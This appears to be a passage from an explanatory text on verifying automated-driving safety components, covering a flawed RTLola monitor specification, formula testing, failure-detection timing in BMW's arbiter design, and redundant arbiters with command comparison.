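Torens and colleagues published an example that has a similar problem. At distances beyond 14 nautical miles, a sensor's bearing error must not exceed 0.8 degrees. The RTLola version treats the requirement as met when the error is above 0.8, so it would raise an alarm for an accurate sensor but not for an inaccurate one. This may just be a slip in the paper, but even a correct compiler would turn this specification into a faulty monitor.

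Engineers can catch many such errors by testing each formula on short sequences for which they already know the answer. For a rule against switching back and forth, one test sequence should do that. Schmid and colleagues did something similar by reversing parts of their formulas and confirming that NuSMV then reported a violation. This shows that the checker is testing the formula, but not that the formula means what its writers intended.

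Timing can also cause a system with correct logic to fail. BMW's design has 200 milliseconds to activate a fallback, and the arbiter waits until several signals are missing before it treats a component as failed. If it waits for three missing signals and they are due every 50 milliseconds, it detects the failure after about 150 milliseconds and has 50 left to switch. If they are due every 100 milliseconds, detection takes 300 milliseconds and the arbiter misses the deadline.

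### Duplicating the arbiter

The computer that runs the arbiter can also fail, even if the software has been proven correct. Designers can run the same arbiter on two computers and start a fallback if their results differ, or run it on three and follow the majority.

As with monitors, the copies help much less if they tend to fail together. Separate power supplies and processors of different designs reduce that risk. With two computers, the car will also start its fallback about twice as often as it would with one computer whose failures it could always detect, because a failure in either computer can cause a disagreement.

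Running identical copies of the arbiter can keep it working when a processor fails, but the copies share any error in its logic. Model checking can find such errors, so designers need both.

Something still has to compare the copies, and a single comparator would be another component that every command passes through. Designers can avoid this by having the brakes and the steering each compare the commands they receive. But if a message gets lost, the brakes might follow one arbiter and the steering another, so the car could steer around the van according to one plan while braking according to a different one. Numbering the plans helps too, if the brakes and steering confirm that they have the same number before they act. That confirmation takes time and can fail, so engineers have to include it in the model they check.
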